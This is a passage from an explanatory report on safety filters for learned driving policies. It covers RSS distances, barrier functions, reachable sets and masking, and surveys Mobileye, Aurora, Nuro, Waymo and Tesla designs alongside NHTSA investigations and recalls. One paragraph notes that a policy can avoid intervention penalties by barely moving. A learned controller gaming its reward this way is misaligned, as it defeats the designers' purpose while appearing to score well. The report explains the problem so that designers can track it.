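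Finally, the fallback plan has to end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely. Stopping in a motorway lane doesn't meet this requirement, because another vehicle may hit the car from behind. In practice, designers often require only that the car not be at fault for a collision.

### A following distance with stated assumptions

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) states what a car may assume about other drivers and turns this into a minimum distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. It formalises five rules:

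- Don't hit a car from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on the right of way.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2bᵣ) − v_f²/(2b_f)

where vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car may accelerate at up to a during the response and then brakes at bᵣ or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_f. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

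Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second. The response takes 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during that time, and the braking rates are 4 behind and 8 in front. The calculation is then:

| Part of the formula | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car's travel at its initial speed during the response | 15.0 m |
| Extra travel from accelerating | 0.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance from 31 m/s | 120.1 m |
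| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | −56.25 m |
| Minimum distance | 79.1 m |

As long as the gap is larger than this, the policy may take any action. Once the gap is too small, the rear car has 0.5 seconds to respond and must then brake at 4 metres per second squared or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped while the gap is too small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided the front car brakes no harder than assumed and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule, along with a version for cars driving towards each other.

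In the version for oncoming cars, the gap must cover the distance both cars travel while responding and braking. If each drives at 15 metres per second and the other values stay the same, each needs 39.75 metres, so the cars must be at least 79.5 metres apart. This matters when a car overtakes on a two-way road.

With many cars nearby, the filter can calculate a maximum acceleration for each one and apply the lowest. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up. If they also required it to accelerate away from a tailgater, there could be times when it had to both accelerate and brake, which is impossible.

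### What the assumptions cost

The guarantee depends heavily on how hard the front car can brake. If it brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops within 45 metres. A rear car that started 79.1 metres behind and brakes at exactly 4 will then hit it at about 9.5 metres per second. Braking at 4.5 would prevent this collision, so a car that brakes harder than the minimum has some protection against a wrong assumption about the front car's braking.

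If a designer assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the minimum distance would be 135 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the assumed values, because those values determine how often the assumptions fail and how much the car slows traffic.

Even a 79-metre gap is long enough to tempt other drivers to cut in. Suppose one does so 40 metres ahead, also travelling at 30 metres per second. If the automated car holds its speed while it responds, it then has to brake at 4 metres per second squared for about 1.2 seconds, which reduces its speed to about 25 metres per second. On a busy motorway, this could happen every few minutes, and each time the cars behind would have to slow down too.

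If the automated car can reliably brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the required distance falls to 39 metres and the same cut-in needs no braking. But on a wet road where the car can only reach 4 m/s², a gap of 39 metres would be far too small. So the filter needs a reliable estimate of grip, or it must always assume 4 m/s².

### The nearest allowed steering

A following rule that only makes the car brake can be abrupt. A control barrier function instead restricts how quickly the car may approach the safety limit, so the filter starts with small corrections and increases them as the car gets closer. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) applied this method to lane keeping and cruise control in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*.

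Let B be the remaining room. It is positive when the car is safe, so it has the opposite sign to the constraint function h. The filter requires

rate of change of B ≥ −αB

where α is a positive number. With α = 1 per second and 0.4 metres of room, the room may shrink by at most 0.4 metres per second. At B = 0 it may not shrink at all.

For the lane, Ames and colleagues assume a car 6 feet wide in a 12-foot lane, so its centre may move about 0.9 metres to either side. For a car drifting towards one line, the room is

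B = 0.9 − y − v²/(2m)

where y is its distance from the lane's centre, v is its speed towards the line, and m is the largest sideways acceleration it may use. The last term is the distance needed to stop the drift. It also makes the filter work: without it, the rate of change of B would be −v, which steering can't alter instantly.

If u is the sideways acceleration towards the line, the rate of change of B is −v(1 + u/m). The barrier condition then becomes

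u ≤ m × (αB/v − 1)

The filter chooses the allowed value of u closest to the policy's proposal by minimising

(u − proposed u)²

subject to this condition and to u staying between −m and m. With a single input, the filter only has to compare two numbers. With steering and braking together, it solves a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and reliably.

Suppose the car is 0.4 metres from the centre and drifts outwards at 0.8 metres per second, with m = 2 metres per second squared. Stopping the drift takes 0.16 metres, so B = 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.34. With α = 1, the sideways acceleration u must be −1.15 or lower, so the filter changes a proposed 0 to −1.15 but passes a proposed −1.5. With α = 3, u may be as high as +0.55, so the filter would pass both proposals. A larger α gives the policy more freedom but leads to later, sharper corrections.

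With this B, an allowed action always exists, because even when no room is left, the condition requires only u = −m, which is within the car's limits. Ames and colleagues' first cruise-control filter lacked this property. It enforced a gap of 1.8 seconds, or 54 metres at 30 metres per second, but placed no limit on the braking force. In a simulation, the car kept the required gap but exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration. They then derived new barrier functions that account for the braking limits, so that the filter starts slowing the car early enough to stay within them.

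The filter works regardless of how the policy chooses its proposed action. Xu, Grizzle and colleagues (2016) combined steering and speed filters in *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* and showed that the filters can also be wrapped around an existing controller whose inner workings are unknown. They tested the combination in CarSim, an industry-standard vehicle simulator. A neural network could replace the existing controller, because the safety guarantee comes from the barrier functions.

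### When the barrier's model is wrong

The filter needs a model of the car. Ames and colleagues assume that the tyres respond linearly to steering, so their guarantee, like the linear guarantees for training, fails once the tyres slide.

The barrier condition also applies only to a single instant, but the computer holds each action for a whole step. Suppose α = 20 and a car has 0.04 metres of room while drifting at 0.8 metres per second. The condition allows it to keep drifting at that speed, but if the next update comes 0.1 seconds later, the car will have moved 0.08 metres, twice the room it had.

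A version for discrete steps, which Zhao and colleagues describe, avoids this by testing the next state directly:

B(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × B(current state)

With η = 0.1, the car may use at most 10% of its remaining room per step. The method learns the unknown part of the car's motion from data and adds an allowance for uncertainty. Its guarantee holds only if the uncertainty estimate is accurate, which is hard to ensure on types of road missing from the data.

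Measuring every quantity in the barrier function can also be difficult. *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles* (2023) describes a filter that corrects a controller meant to smooth traffic. A second version estimates the traffic's state from partial measurements. An error in that estimate affects the filter in the same way as a wrong distance to the lorry.

Finding a suitable barrier function is also difficult, particularly when obstacles move. A car keeping to its lane has two edges and a simple stopping distance to account for, but at a junction its remaining room depends on several drivers, each of whom may turn, stop or continue.

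### Planning several seconds ahead

A planner can do without a barrier function by checking a whole sequence of actions. It considers plans that keep every predicted state within the limits and end in a state where the car can safely remain. Among these, it looks for the plan whose first action is closest to the policy's proposal. The car carries out only that action, then plans again. If the planner finds no such plan at some step, the car continues with the previous one.

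Fast solvers exist for convex problems. Limits on speed and acceleration are convex, but a minimum distance from another car is not. Positions ten metres behind and ten metres in front of the other car may both be allowed, while the point halfway between them is inside that car. The designer can make the problem convex by deciding in advance to stay behind the other car, but then the vehicle can't overtake unless a separate part of the system chooses when to pass.

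In *DRIVE*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) combined hard limits with a constraint learned from recordings of human driving. The hard limits include a top speed of 13.9 metres per second, a maximum acceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a gap of at least ten metres to the car in front. They call their planner convex but list the gap as a non-convex constraint, which a convex solver can't enforce unless it is first replaced with a convex one.

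The reported success rate is 86%, with no violations of the learned constraint. A violation here means a departure from human driving habits, not a collision. A fixed gap of ten metres may be too short. If both cars are travelling at 13.9 metres per second and the one in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared, a following car that responds after half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs a gap of about 14 metres to avoid a collision.

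Numerical errors can also prevent the solver from finding a safe action when one exists. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports this problem when correcting unsafe actions to the nearest safe one, and advises against this correction method unless a barrier function or planner is already available. It prefers the simpler method of replacing an unsafe action with a fallback or a random action from the safe set.

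### Where other cars could be

A reachable set contains every position that a vehicle could occupy at a given time. The filter calculates one for its own car and one for each surrounding vehicle, and rejects an action if the car's set might overlap with any of the others.

Suppose an automated car travelling at 25 metres per second is about to move into the left lane, where another car is 30 metres behind it and travelling at 30 metres per second. The other car can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and brake at up to 8. After three seconds, its front could be anywhere from 24 to 69 metres ahead of where the automated car's rear bumper started. If the automated car holds its speed, its rear bumper will be at 75 metres, beyond the other car's reach. After four seconds, however, the other car could have reached 106 metres, past the automated car's rear bumper at 100.

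A filter that looks three seconds ahead would therefore allow the lane change, and one that looks four seconds ahead would reject it. Looking further ahead isn't always better, because a collision here would require the other driver to accelerate for about three and a half seconds towards a car in plain view. Without some assumption that drivers react to each other, the reachable sets grow until they block almost every lane change in dense traffic.

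RSS assumes that the driver behind will react by braking, but the gap it requires depends on what the automated car might do next. If the automated car holds its speed, a following driver who responds in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs a gap of only 7.25 metres. If the automated car might have to brake at 8 metres per second squared, the required gap is 96 metres. The filter therefore has to check the road ahead of the automated car before it can determine whether the gap behind is large enough.

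Calculating the reachable sets is also demanding. *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) lists computing time, memory and dependence on accurate predictions as the remaining problems in complex traffic. Some methods reduce the delay by calculating the sets partly in advance. If the calculation still takes too long, the filter can use the fallback plan from the previous step, which doesn't depend on the new result.

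### Masking unsafe lane changes

Masking works for a short list of manoeuvres as it does for trading orders. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026), for example, the policy can speed up, hold speed, slow down, move left or move right. If the gap on the left is too small, a mask removes the left move and leaves the other four options. The designer must make sure that at least one option, such as slowing down in lane, always remains.

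*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied a mask both during and after training. To keep the predictions manageable, it assumed that each road user carries out a single manoeuvre, such as turning or going straight, within the period the mask predicts. The version that needs the least computation considers only the most probable manoeuvre. The mask can guarantee safety only against behaviour it predicts, so this version's guarantee does not cover a driver who has a 10% chance of turning across the car's path, or one who begins a lane change and then abandons it.

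Yan and colleagues use a safe-distance rule to decide which of up to 11 neural networks are active for lane keeping and lane changing. They tested their system in the open-source driving simulator CARLA with at least four surrounding vehicles, and report that it was substantially safer and more efficient than other recent methods in two-lane traffic. The networks received the exact positions and speeds of those vehicles from the simulator, so the tests didn't include perception errors.

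Masking can also slow progress. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a driving comparison by Wang in which a policy with masked manoeuvres reached its goal less often than one with a filter that moved its actions to the nearest safe value. The masked policy had only three actions, which may explain the difference. If gentle braking isn't an option, removing "hold speed" may force the car to brake hard.

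More recent work tries to reduce this caution by changing the safe region from scene to scene. In *Brain-SAD*, Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) note that an overly restrictive boundary lowers the reward a policy can achieve. Their system predicts how the surrounding traffic will develop and tightens or loosens the boundary accordingly. They report a higher success rate and faster trips than existing methods. But if a learned prediction can loosen the boundary, the hard guarantee is lost unless a separate check confirms that every newly allowed action still leaves a fallback.

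### What a policy learns from corrections

A filter that is active during training also changes what the policy learns. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating towards a slow lorry, and the filter brakes instead. The car avoids a collision and continues to earn reward. The training program must then credit that reward to either the proposed acceleration or the braking that replaced it.

If the training program records the proposed action when the filter brakes instead, the policy learns that accelerating towards lorries is harmless. It may come to rely on the filter for ordinary braking, which makes the ride rough and leaves the car without a competent driver if the filter fails. Recording the braking causes the same mismatch for proximal policy optimisation as recording a corrected portfolio weight. The program can also record the proposed action and subtract a penalty from the reward when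 the filter intervenes.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compared these options on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, using five training algorithms and ten training runs for each. Policies with a filter never broke the limits, while those without one still did after training had converged. Policies trained with the penalty earned the highest reward and needed the fewest interventions on the drone task, and on average they outperformed policies trained without a filter. Recording the corrected action helped when the filter replaced an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, but hurt when it used a different replacement.

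Choosing the nearest safe action also often moved the drone to the edge of the safe region, where fewer safe actions were available at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, the filter had very few safe actions left to choose from. A filter could avoid this by correcting further than necessary, but it would then interfere more with the policy's plans.

These tasks are much simpler than traffic, and both have safe regions that don't depend on other drivers.

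### Training with the filter or adding it later

A policy trained without a filter can explore dangerous states in a simulator and learn what happens there. Zhao and colleagues point out that methods guaranteeing safety during training are usually more conservative because the policy explores fewer states. But limiting the available actions can also speed up learning, as the built-in bounds of De Cooman and colleagues did on the highway.

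Adding the filter only after training can put the policy in situations it rarely encountered. Suppose the policy learned to follow other cars at 40 metres, and the filter requires 79. The policy will keep commanding acceleration to close the gap and the filter will keep blocking those commands, so the car may alternate between accelerating and braking. Yan and colleagues describe similar sudden changes when a system switches between a learned policy and a conventional controller.

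*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) took policies that had learned to drive but were still unsafe, then continued their training with a safety filter and a penalty each time the filter intervened. It compared several filters over 20 training runs, and only those with a built-in backup prevented all collisions during this second stage.

Every 20 training rounds, the researchers also tested the policies for eight simulated minutes, both with and without the filter. Comparing the two shows whether a policy has learned to drive safely or relies on corrections. With the paper's own barrier-function filter, the second stage made the policy safe in the tests without a filter. When active, the filter changed 6.1% of the policy's actions, down from 13.7% before the second stage.

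A special safety reward without a filter reduced collisions by about as much, but the cars had to crash during training for the policy to learn from it. This is a strong reason to keep the filter on for a policy that continues to learn on real roads. In a simulator, the main benefit of training with the filter is that it overrides the policy's actions less often once the car is on the road.

A policy can also avoid the penalty for interventions by hardly moving. If the filter is very cautious, parking at the roadside may earn more reward than driving with frequent corrections. The designer should therefore track the car's progress as well as the number of interventions. A fall in interventions from 13.7% to 6.1% is an improvement only if the car still completes its trips at a reasonable speed.

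The filter should also stay in place after training, even if the policy passes its tests without it. Eight minutes of simulated driving may not include an unusual manoeuvre by another driver that the policy handles badly. The filter still changes 6.1% of the policy's actions. Some of those corrections may be unnecessary, but the policy alone is not guaranteed to act safely when a correction is needed.

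## What driving developers say and build

Most developers of self-driving vehicles now let neural networks make many driving decisions, but they disagree about what should check those decisions before the vehicle acts on them. Researchers at Mobileye proposed a planner with no learned parts. The truck developer Aurora writes some limits into the step that selects each manoeuvre, while Nuro trained a second network to judge risk. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has a separate validation layer that is partly AI. Tesla relies on the human driver as the final check in the cars it sells to the public. Each company earns, or hopes to earn, money from the kind of system it recommends.

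### Learned goals and an unlearned planner

In a 2016 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that a reward penalty handles very rare accidents poorly, and concluded that hard constraints belong "outside" the learning framework. They split the driving policy into a neural network, which chooses goals for the car, and a conventional planner, which looks for a path that serves those goals and satisfies the constraints. Training changes only the network.

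The paper's example is a double merge, where two streams of traffic come together for about 100 metres and then separate. Cars from each side may need to cross to the other, and a car that doesn't cross in time ends up on the wrong side. At each decision, the network chooses:

- a target speed
- a target position across the road, which can be the centre of a lane or the line between two lanes
- a label for every other car, which is "give way", "take way" or "offset" (keep the two paths apart).

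The planner scores paths made of ten points, 0.1 seconds apart, and penalises those that depart from the goals. For a car labelled "give way", the automated car should reach the point where their paths cross at least 0.5 seconds after the other car does. If the other car will get there in 0.3 seconds, a path that gets there in 0.4 seconds is 0.4 seconds too early and is penalised, but one that gets there in 0.9 seconds is not.

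These penalties express preferences, but the hard constraints rule out any path that leaves the roadway or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time. The constraints apply whatever goal the network chooses. If it wrongly chooses "take way" for a car that is already very close, the planner still has to discard every path that would hit that car. A bad goal can still make the drive slow or awkward.

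The paper does not include the lane boundary in its examples of hard constraints. The network can choose to "push", which means aiming for the line between two lanes to try to open a gap. So the learned part decides when to cross a lane line, while the unlearned part keeps the car on the road and away from other vehicles.

The planner's guarantees depend on how far ahead it plans. Its ten points cover one second, but a car travelling at the paper's speed of 16 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 2.7 seconds to stop. A path can therefore satisfy the constraints and still end in a state from which the car can't recover, unless the planner also restricts the path's final state. The collision constraint also uses a single predicted path for each vehicle, so it doesn't protect against a driver who departs from that path. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Mobileye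 published a year later, replaced that prediction with stated limits on how hard other drivers may brake or accelerate.

The system splits the network's decision into a series of smaller ones, each with its own small network, to make the goals easier to learn. The car first determines whether it is in the merging area or approaching it, then whether to change lanes, whether to go, push or stay, what to do about speed, and finally how to label each car. A whole merge takes about 250 steps, but once the lane decision is fixed, the labels can be evaluated over only 20 to 30 steps, which makes the learning signal much less noisy.

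Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first trained these networks to imitate human drivers. They then divided the simulated cars into two groups and trained one while keeping the other fixed, swapping roles over ten rounds. They describe the experiment as a demonstration, not a reproducible test, and the sensing, simulator, planner and some of the data were proprietary. They published videos of the merges but no collision rate and no comparison with other methods. The paper makes a good argument for separating goals from constraints, but it doesn't measure how well the two work together.

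### Aurora's invariants

Aurora also keeps some limits out of the learned part, but it enforces them at two different points. Bagnell explains in *AI Alignment* (2024) that Aurora's system proposes a broad set of manoeuvres many times per second, ranks them and follows the best. It applies simple requirements to the proposals. For example, it only proposes paths that a truck could drive with its steering, throttle and brakes, which is a form of output construction.

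At the ranking stage, Aurora applies requirements that are harder to build into a proposal, such as that the truck shouldn't avoid an expected collision by causing a new one. Aurora also specifies "invariants", properties that must hold throughout the drive, such as staying on the roadway. Bagnell considers these especially useful for rare events, such as a car driving the wrong way on a motorway, where there are few recordings of good human driving or the human drivers made mistakes.

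Everything else comes mainly from data. Aurora trains a scoring function to give the highest scores to the manoeuvres that expert drivers chose. People label the better choice in virtual tests when no suitable recordings exist.

Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, explains this division with the example of a truck changing lanes. The right decision is obvious if the next lane is empty or another vehicle is alongside. When the gap is small, it depends on whether the driver behind is slowing to make room and how soon the truck has to exit. Urmson doubts that anyone can write adequate rules for this, so the system learns it, while the duty to stop at a red light is clear enough to write down.

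He also predicts that developers of pure end-to-end systems, where one network turns sensor data directly into driving commands, will have to add rules afterwards. For instance, a network that imitates people will learn to roll through stop signs because many people do. Its developers would then patch the output for stop signs, and later for other problems as they appear.

How well an invariant can keep a truck on the roadway depends on the proposals available to the system. Suppose every proposal that keeps the truck on the road leads to a collision, and the only other one takes it onto the verge. If the ranking stage removes every off-road proposal, the truck collides. If it only gives them a very low score, the truck may leave the road, which could be the better outcome, but then staying on the road isn't an invariant. Bagnell doesn't explain which of these Aurora's system does. He points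 out that such a rule needs an internal representation of the roadway, so if that representation is wrong, the truck can leave the road without breaking the rule as written.

Aurora sells driverless freight haulage, and Urmson calls its approach the only safe and viable one. Neither post gives a violation rate for any of the invariants.

### Nuro's learned recovery policy

Nuro went further and let training produce both the check and the fallback. Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues (2024), in *CIMRL*, describe a system that works as follows:

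1. A network trained on human driving proposes several paths, and a conventional planner can add more.
2. A risk network estimates the expected future cost of each path, with later costs counting for less.
3. If at least one path is below a set risk threshold, the main policy chooses among the paths below it.
4. If none is, a recovery policy takes over and chooses a path to reduce the risk.

This method enforces a soft limit, although it resembles an action filter with a fallback action. The risk is an average over possible outcomes, and the threshold allows some of it. A network estimates that risk, so a dangerous path may pass. The recovery policy can choose only from the paths it is given, so it can't brake hard unless one of them includes hard braking. That is a good reason to add paths from a conventional planner.

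Training also accounts for risk below the threshold in the main policy. It divides the expected reward of each path by a number that grows with the path's estimated risk, which avoids an abrupt change in behaviour when the recovery policy takes over.

Booher and colleagues tested the system in Waymax, a simulator based on recorded traffic. The MTR network proposes the paths, and two versions in the table follow its proposals directly. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

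| Method | Runs with a collision | Runs that left the road |
|---|---|---|
| MTR, most probable path | 41.3% | 14.2% |
| MTR, randomly drawn path | 43.3% | 15.4% |
| SAC | 18.0% | 24.7% |
| CIMRL | 16.8% | 21.7% |

Choosing among the paths cut collisions by more than half, but the car left the road about 50% more often than when it followed the most probable path. Booher and colleagues call this result competitive and attribute the high off-road rate to MTR, whose target points swing off the road when small errors in the car's heading build up. That doesn't explain the increase, because following the most probable path also relies on MTR. The system may have avoided some collisions by driving off the road.

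They also used 30,000 of Nuro's own scenes, selected to be difficult. On a scale where a policy that only imitates human drivers scores 100, collisions fell to 82 and cases where the car got stuck fell to 55. With paths from the conventional planner added, stuck cases fell much further, to 17, but collisions were slightly higher, at 88. Without absolute rates, it's impossible to tell how often either version crashed.

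No policy could have reached zero collisions in this test, because the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and didn't react. If the automated car brakes slightly earlier than the car in the recording did, the vehicle behind may hit it. That makes the test unsuitable for a hard collision limit, although it can still be used to tell which of two policies is better. Booher and colleagues write that the evaluation gave them the confidence to run these policies on public roads, but they don't report how the policies performed there.

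### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo also has a learned driver, a generative model that produces the car's path, but a separate onboard validation layer verifies that path. Waymo described this design in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025. By then, the company had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver.

The parts of Waymo's path-producing model exchange learned signals that people can't read directly, but the model also outputs readable descriptions of objects, their properties and the layout of the road. Waymo gives safety validation in the car as one reason for this. For example, a program needs the position of a lane line to check whether a path crosses it.

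Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, describes a layer that checks every path the driver proposes against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls this layer "AI-based", with techniques such as reinforcement learning, and also a "hard backstop" against paths that break a limit or risk a collision.

Both descriptions can be true, because "hard" can mean that the car never follows a path the layer has rejected. The layer may still fail to reject some paths it should, depending on which parts are learned.

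Some tests need only arithmetic, with no training. A program can calculate from a path whether the car would have to brake at more than 8 metres per second squared. Once the car has stopped for a school bus, an even simpler rule requires its speed to remain zero while the bus's signals are on. But applying this rule requires identifying the bus and its active signals, and in practice a learned component has to infer both from sensor data. The rule therefore guarantees only that the car stays stopped while the system recognises the signals.

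If the final check also relies on a network, for example to estimate whether a path is dangerous, even that conditional guarantee is lost, leaving only an error rate. Suppose the driver proposes a dangerous path once in 100,000 decisions and the check misses one dangerous path in 100. If the two kinds of error are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in ten million decisions, or about once every 280 hours at ten decisions per second.

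The driver's errors and the check's errors may well not be independent. According to Waymo's December post, the model behind the driver also produces signals for validating the paths. If half of the dangerous paths result from a mistake that the driver and the check share, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, one gets past the check about every 200,000 decisions, or every five and a half hours. These figures only illustrate how shared errors can matter more than the accuracy of the check on its own. To estimate the check's real benefit, Waymo would have to measure how often it fails when the driver is wrong.

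A learned check can still strengthen a written one without weakening its guarantee if it can only reject more paths. The car then follows a path only if both checks accept it. The car also needs a fallback action that satisfies the written limits, in case the learned check rejects every path. If the learned check can instead grant exceptions, such as permission to cross a line because the road ahead seems blocked, the written limit is only as reliable as that judgement. Neither post explains which arrangement Waymo uses, how often the layer misses a violation or what the car does after a rejection.

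A check of physical limits and traffic law would not catch every danger. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane. To recognise such a scene, the company uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, which can prompt the car to take another route. But Waymo considers these models too slow for real-time control, so they can't check every step.

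### The case for end-to-end driving

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi rely more heavily on a single network. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, they are developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, which they describe as capable of humanlike reasoning. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems couldn't meet Waymo's safety bar at its operating scale.

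Critics of end-to-end driving make some of the best arguments for it. Urmson accepts that learned systems outperform hand-designed ones as computing power grows. Waymo once used separate models to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights, but found them impossible to maintain as their number grew. It now prefers a few large models, so that data rather than "brittle human priors" determine what matters.

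A written rule can use only the information its designers chose to represent. If the planner receives only the positions and speeds of other cars, it can't respond to a driver who is looking at a phone. A network connected directly to the cameras could in principle learn to leave that driver more room.

These are strong reasons to use a learned driving policy, but they don't rule out checking its commands with a barrier-function filter, for example. This is difficult in practice because the filter needs the positions of lanes and other vehicles, which a network that outputs only steering commands doesn't provide. The developer must either add a second perception system or train the network to output a description of the scene as well. If the network provides the description, the same errors may affect both its steering and the filter.

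Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. Axios notes that the standards it wants regulators and other companies to adopt would favor Waymo, whose biggest advantage is its long head start in testing and driving data. Its newer rivals benefit if a large neural network can replace much of that testing and data collection.

Tesla's interest is at least as large. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that Tesla, whose car sales are falling, is trying to convince investors that its future lies in self-driving software. The company plans to run driverless taxis and to sell a car without a steering wheel or pedals.

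One of Tesla's commitments is a written limit. *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, from the Swedish news site Dagens PS, reports that Tesla has promised, while seeking approval in the European Union, that its cars won't exceed the speed limit by more than 10%. As a constraint function, this is the car's speed minus 1.1 times the limit. But the car has to know the limit. If it misses a 30 km/h sign and assumes 50, the rule lets it drive at 55. Dagens PS also reports that Tesla's cars had trouble reading and obeying speed limits and road signs in Belgian and Danish tests.

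### Crossing into oncoming traffic

In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving system that covers about 2.9 million vehicles. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries.

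Two crash reports from Tesla, 18 complaints and two media reports allege that cars entered oncoming lanes during or after a turn, crossed double yellow lines while going straight, or tried to turn into a road the wrong way despite signs. Other reports describe cars going through red lights, in some cases after stopping completely. Several of these incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. Tesla has since taken action there, but NHTSA doesn't describe what it did.

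Tesla says FSD is a driver-assistance system that an attentive driver must supervise at all times. The driver is therefore the check on the learned policy, but can enforce a hard lane limit only with enough warning. If a car with 80 centimetres to spare on each side moves sideways at 1 metre per second, it reaches the line in 0.8 seconds. A driver who takes a second to react can't prevent the crossing, but may still have time to avoid a collision.

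Some reports describe the system changing into an oncoming lane, giving drivers little notice or chance to intervene. NHTSA's investigation will assess whether they had enough warning.

By December, NHTSA had received 62 complaints. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asked Tesla for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline was to include what the system perceived, whether this was accurate or conflicted with the map, and what the system planned to do. This would show whether a car failed to detect a double yellow line or detected it and crossed anyway. An action filter that uses the same perception could prevent only the second failure. The reports were still allegations, and NHTSA also asked Tesla for its own assessment of each crash.

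In March 2026, NHTSA escalated a separate investigation into FSD's performance in poor visibility after nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency is concerned that the software didn't alert drivers quickly enough when fog, glare or dust kept the cameras from detecting hazards, the Associated Press reports. Tesla told regulators that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes.

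### Passing stopped school buses

Waymo's cars have no driver to correct them, so any mistake they make on the road has got past every onboard check. On 22 September 2025, one approached a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta while the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down its other side.

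Waymo gave its explanation in a recall filing that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to obstruct priority vehicles such as school buses. In August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

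In these cases, the car had already stopped or slowed down for the bus. The main fault was a wrong prediction that gave priority to the less important of two conflicting requirements, rather than a failure to see the bus. The feature for priority vehicles had existed before without causing this behaviour. An update to one part of the system had changed whether another part obeyed a traffic law.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for the bus, which gives the two requirements an explicit order. The company reported 12 related citations and no collisions. Local police gave a higher count of at least 20 incidents, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

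The filing doesn't mention the validation layer that Waymo described in the same month. Either the layer didn't check this law at the time, or it received the same wrong conclusion about the bus, or it failed to reject the path for some other reason. These problems would need different fixes, and only Waymo can tell which one occurred.

The problem continued after the update. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the Austin school district wrote that Waymo's software updates were "clearly not working as intended". On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, describes what happened next. The car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school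 bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

An explicit order of priorities couldn't have stopped the Waymo car from passing the school bus, because a person, rather than a network, had wrongly told the system that the rule didn't apply. The designer could let a person's answer make the car more cautious but not less, so that a "No" couldn't override sensors that detect an extended stop arm. But the car would then stay stuck behind anything it mistook for an active school bus, which is presumably why Waymo has people for it to ask. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers did no better on that occasion.

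In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the review covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Citations are an incomplete measure because police can issue them only for violations they learn about.

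Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 involved roads that its cars should not have entered. The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles whose software could let them drive into motorway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The May recall concerned flooded lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that on faster roads, a car could detect a lane that might be impassable and slow down without stopping. To fix that, the car needs both a rule that makes it stop when it detects such a lane and the ability to detect the water early enough to stop in time.

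## What trading firms say and supervisors require

Trading firms have published much less than driving developers about how they limit learned policies. A J.P. Morgan team described the problem in 2018, and a few practitioners have since described how they train such policies, but they don't explain how a hard position cap works in live trading. Supervisors are more specific. US and EU rules require firms to check orders before they reach an exchange, and the checks apply to the order itself, regardless of how the firm's program chose it.

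### Bad actions and prohibited actions

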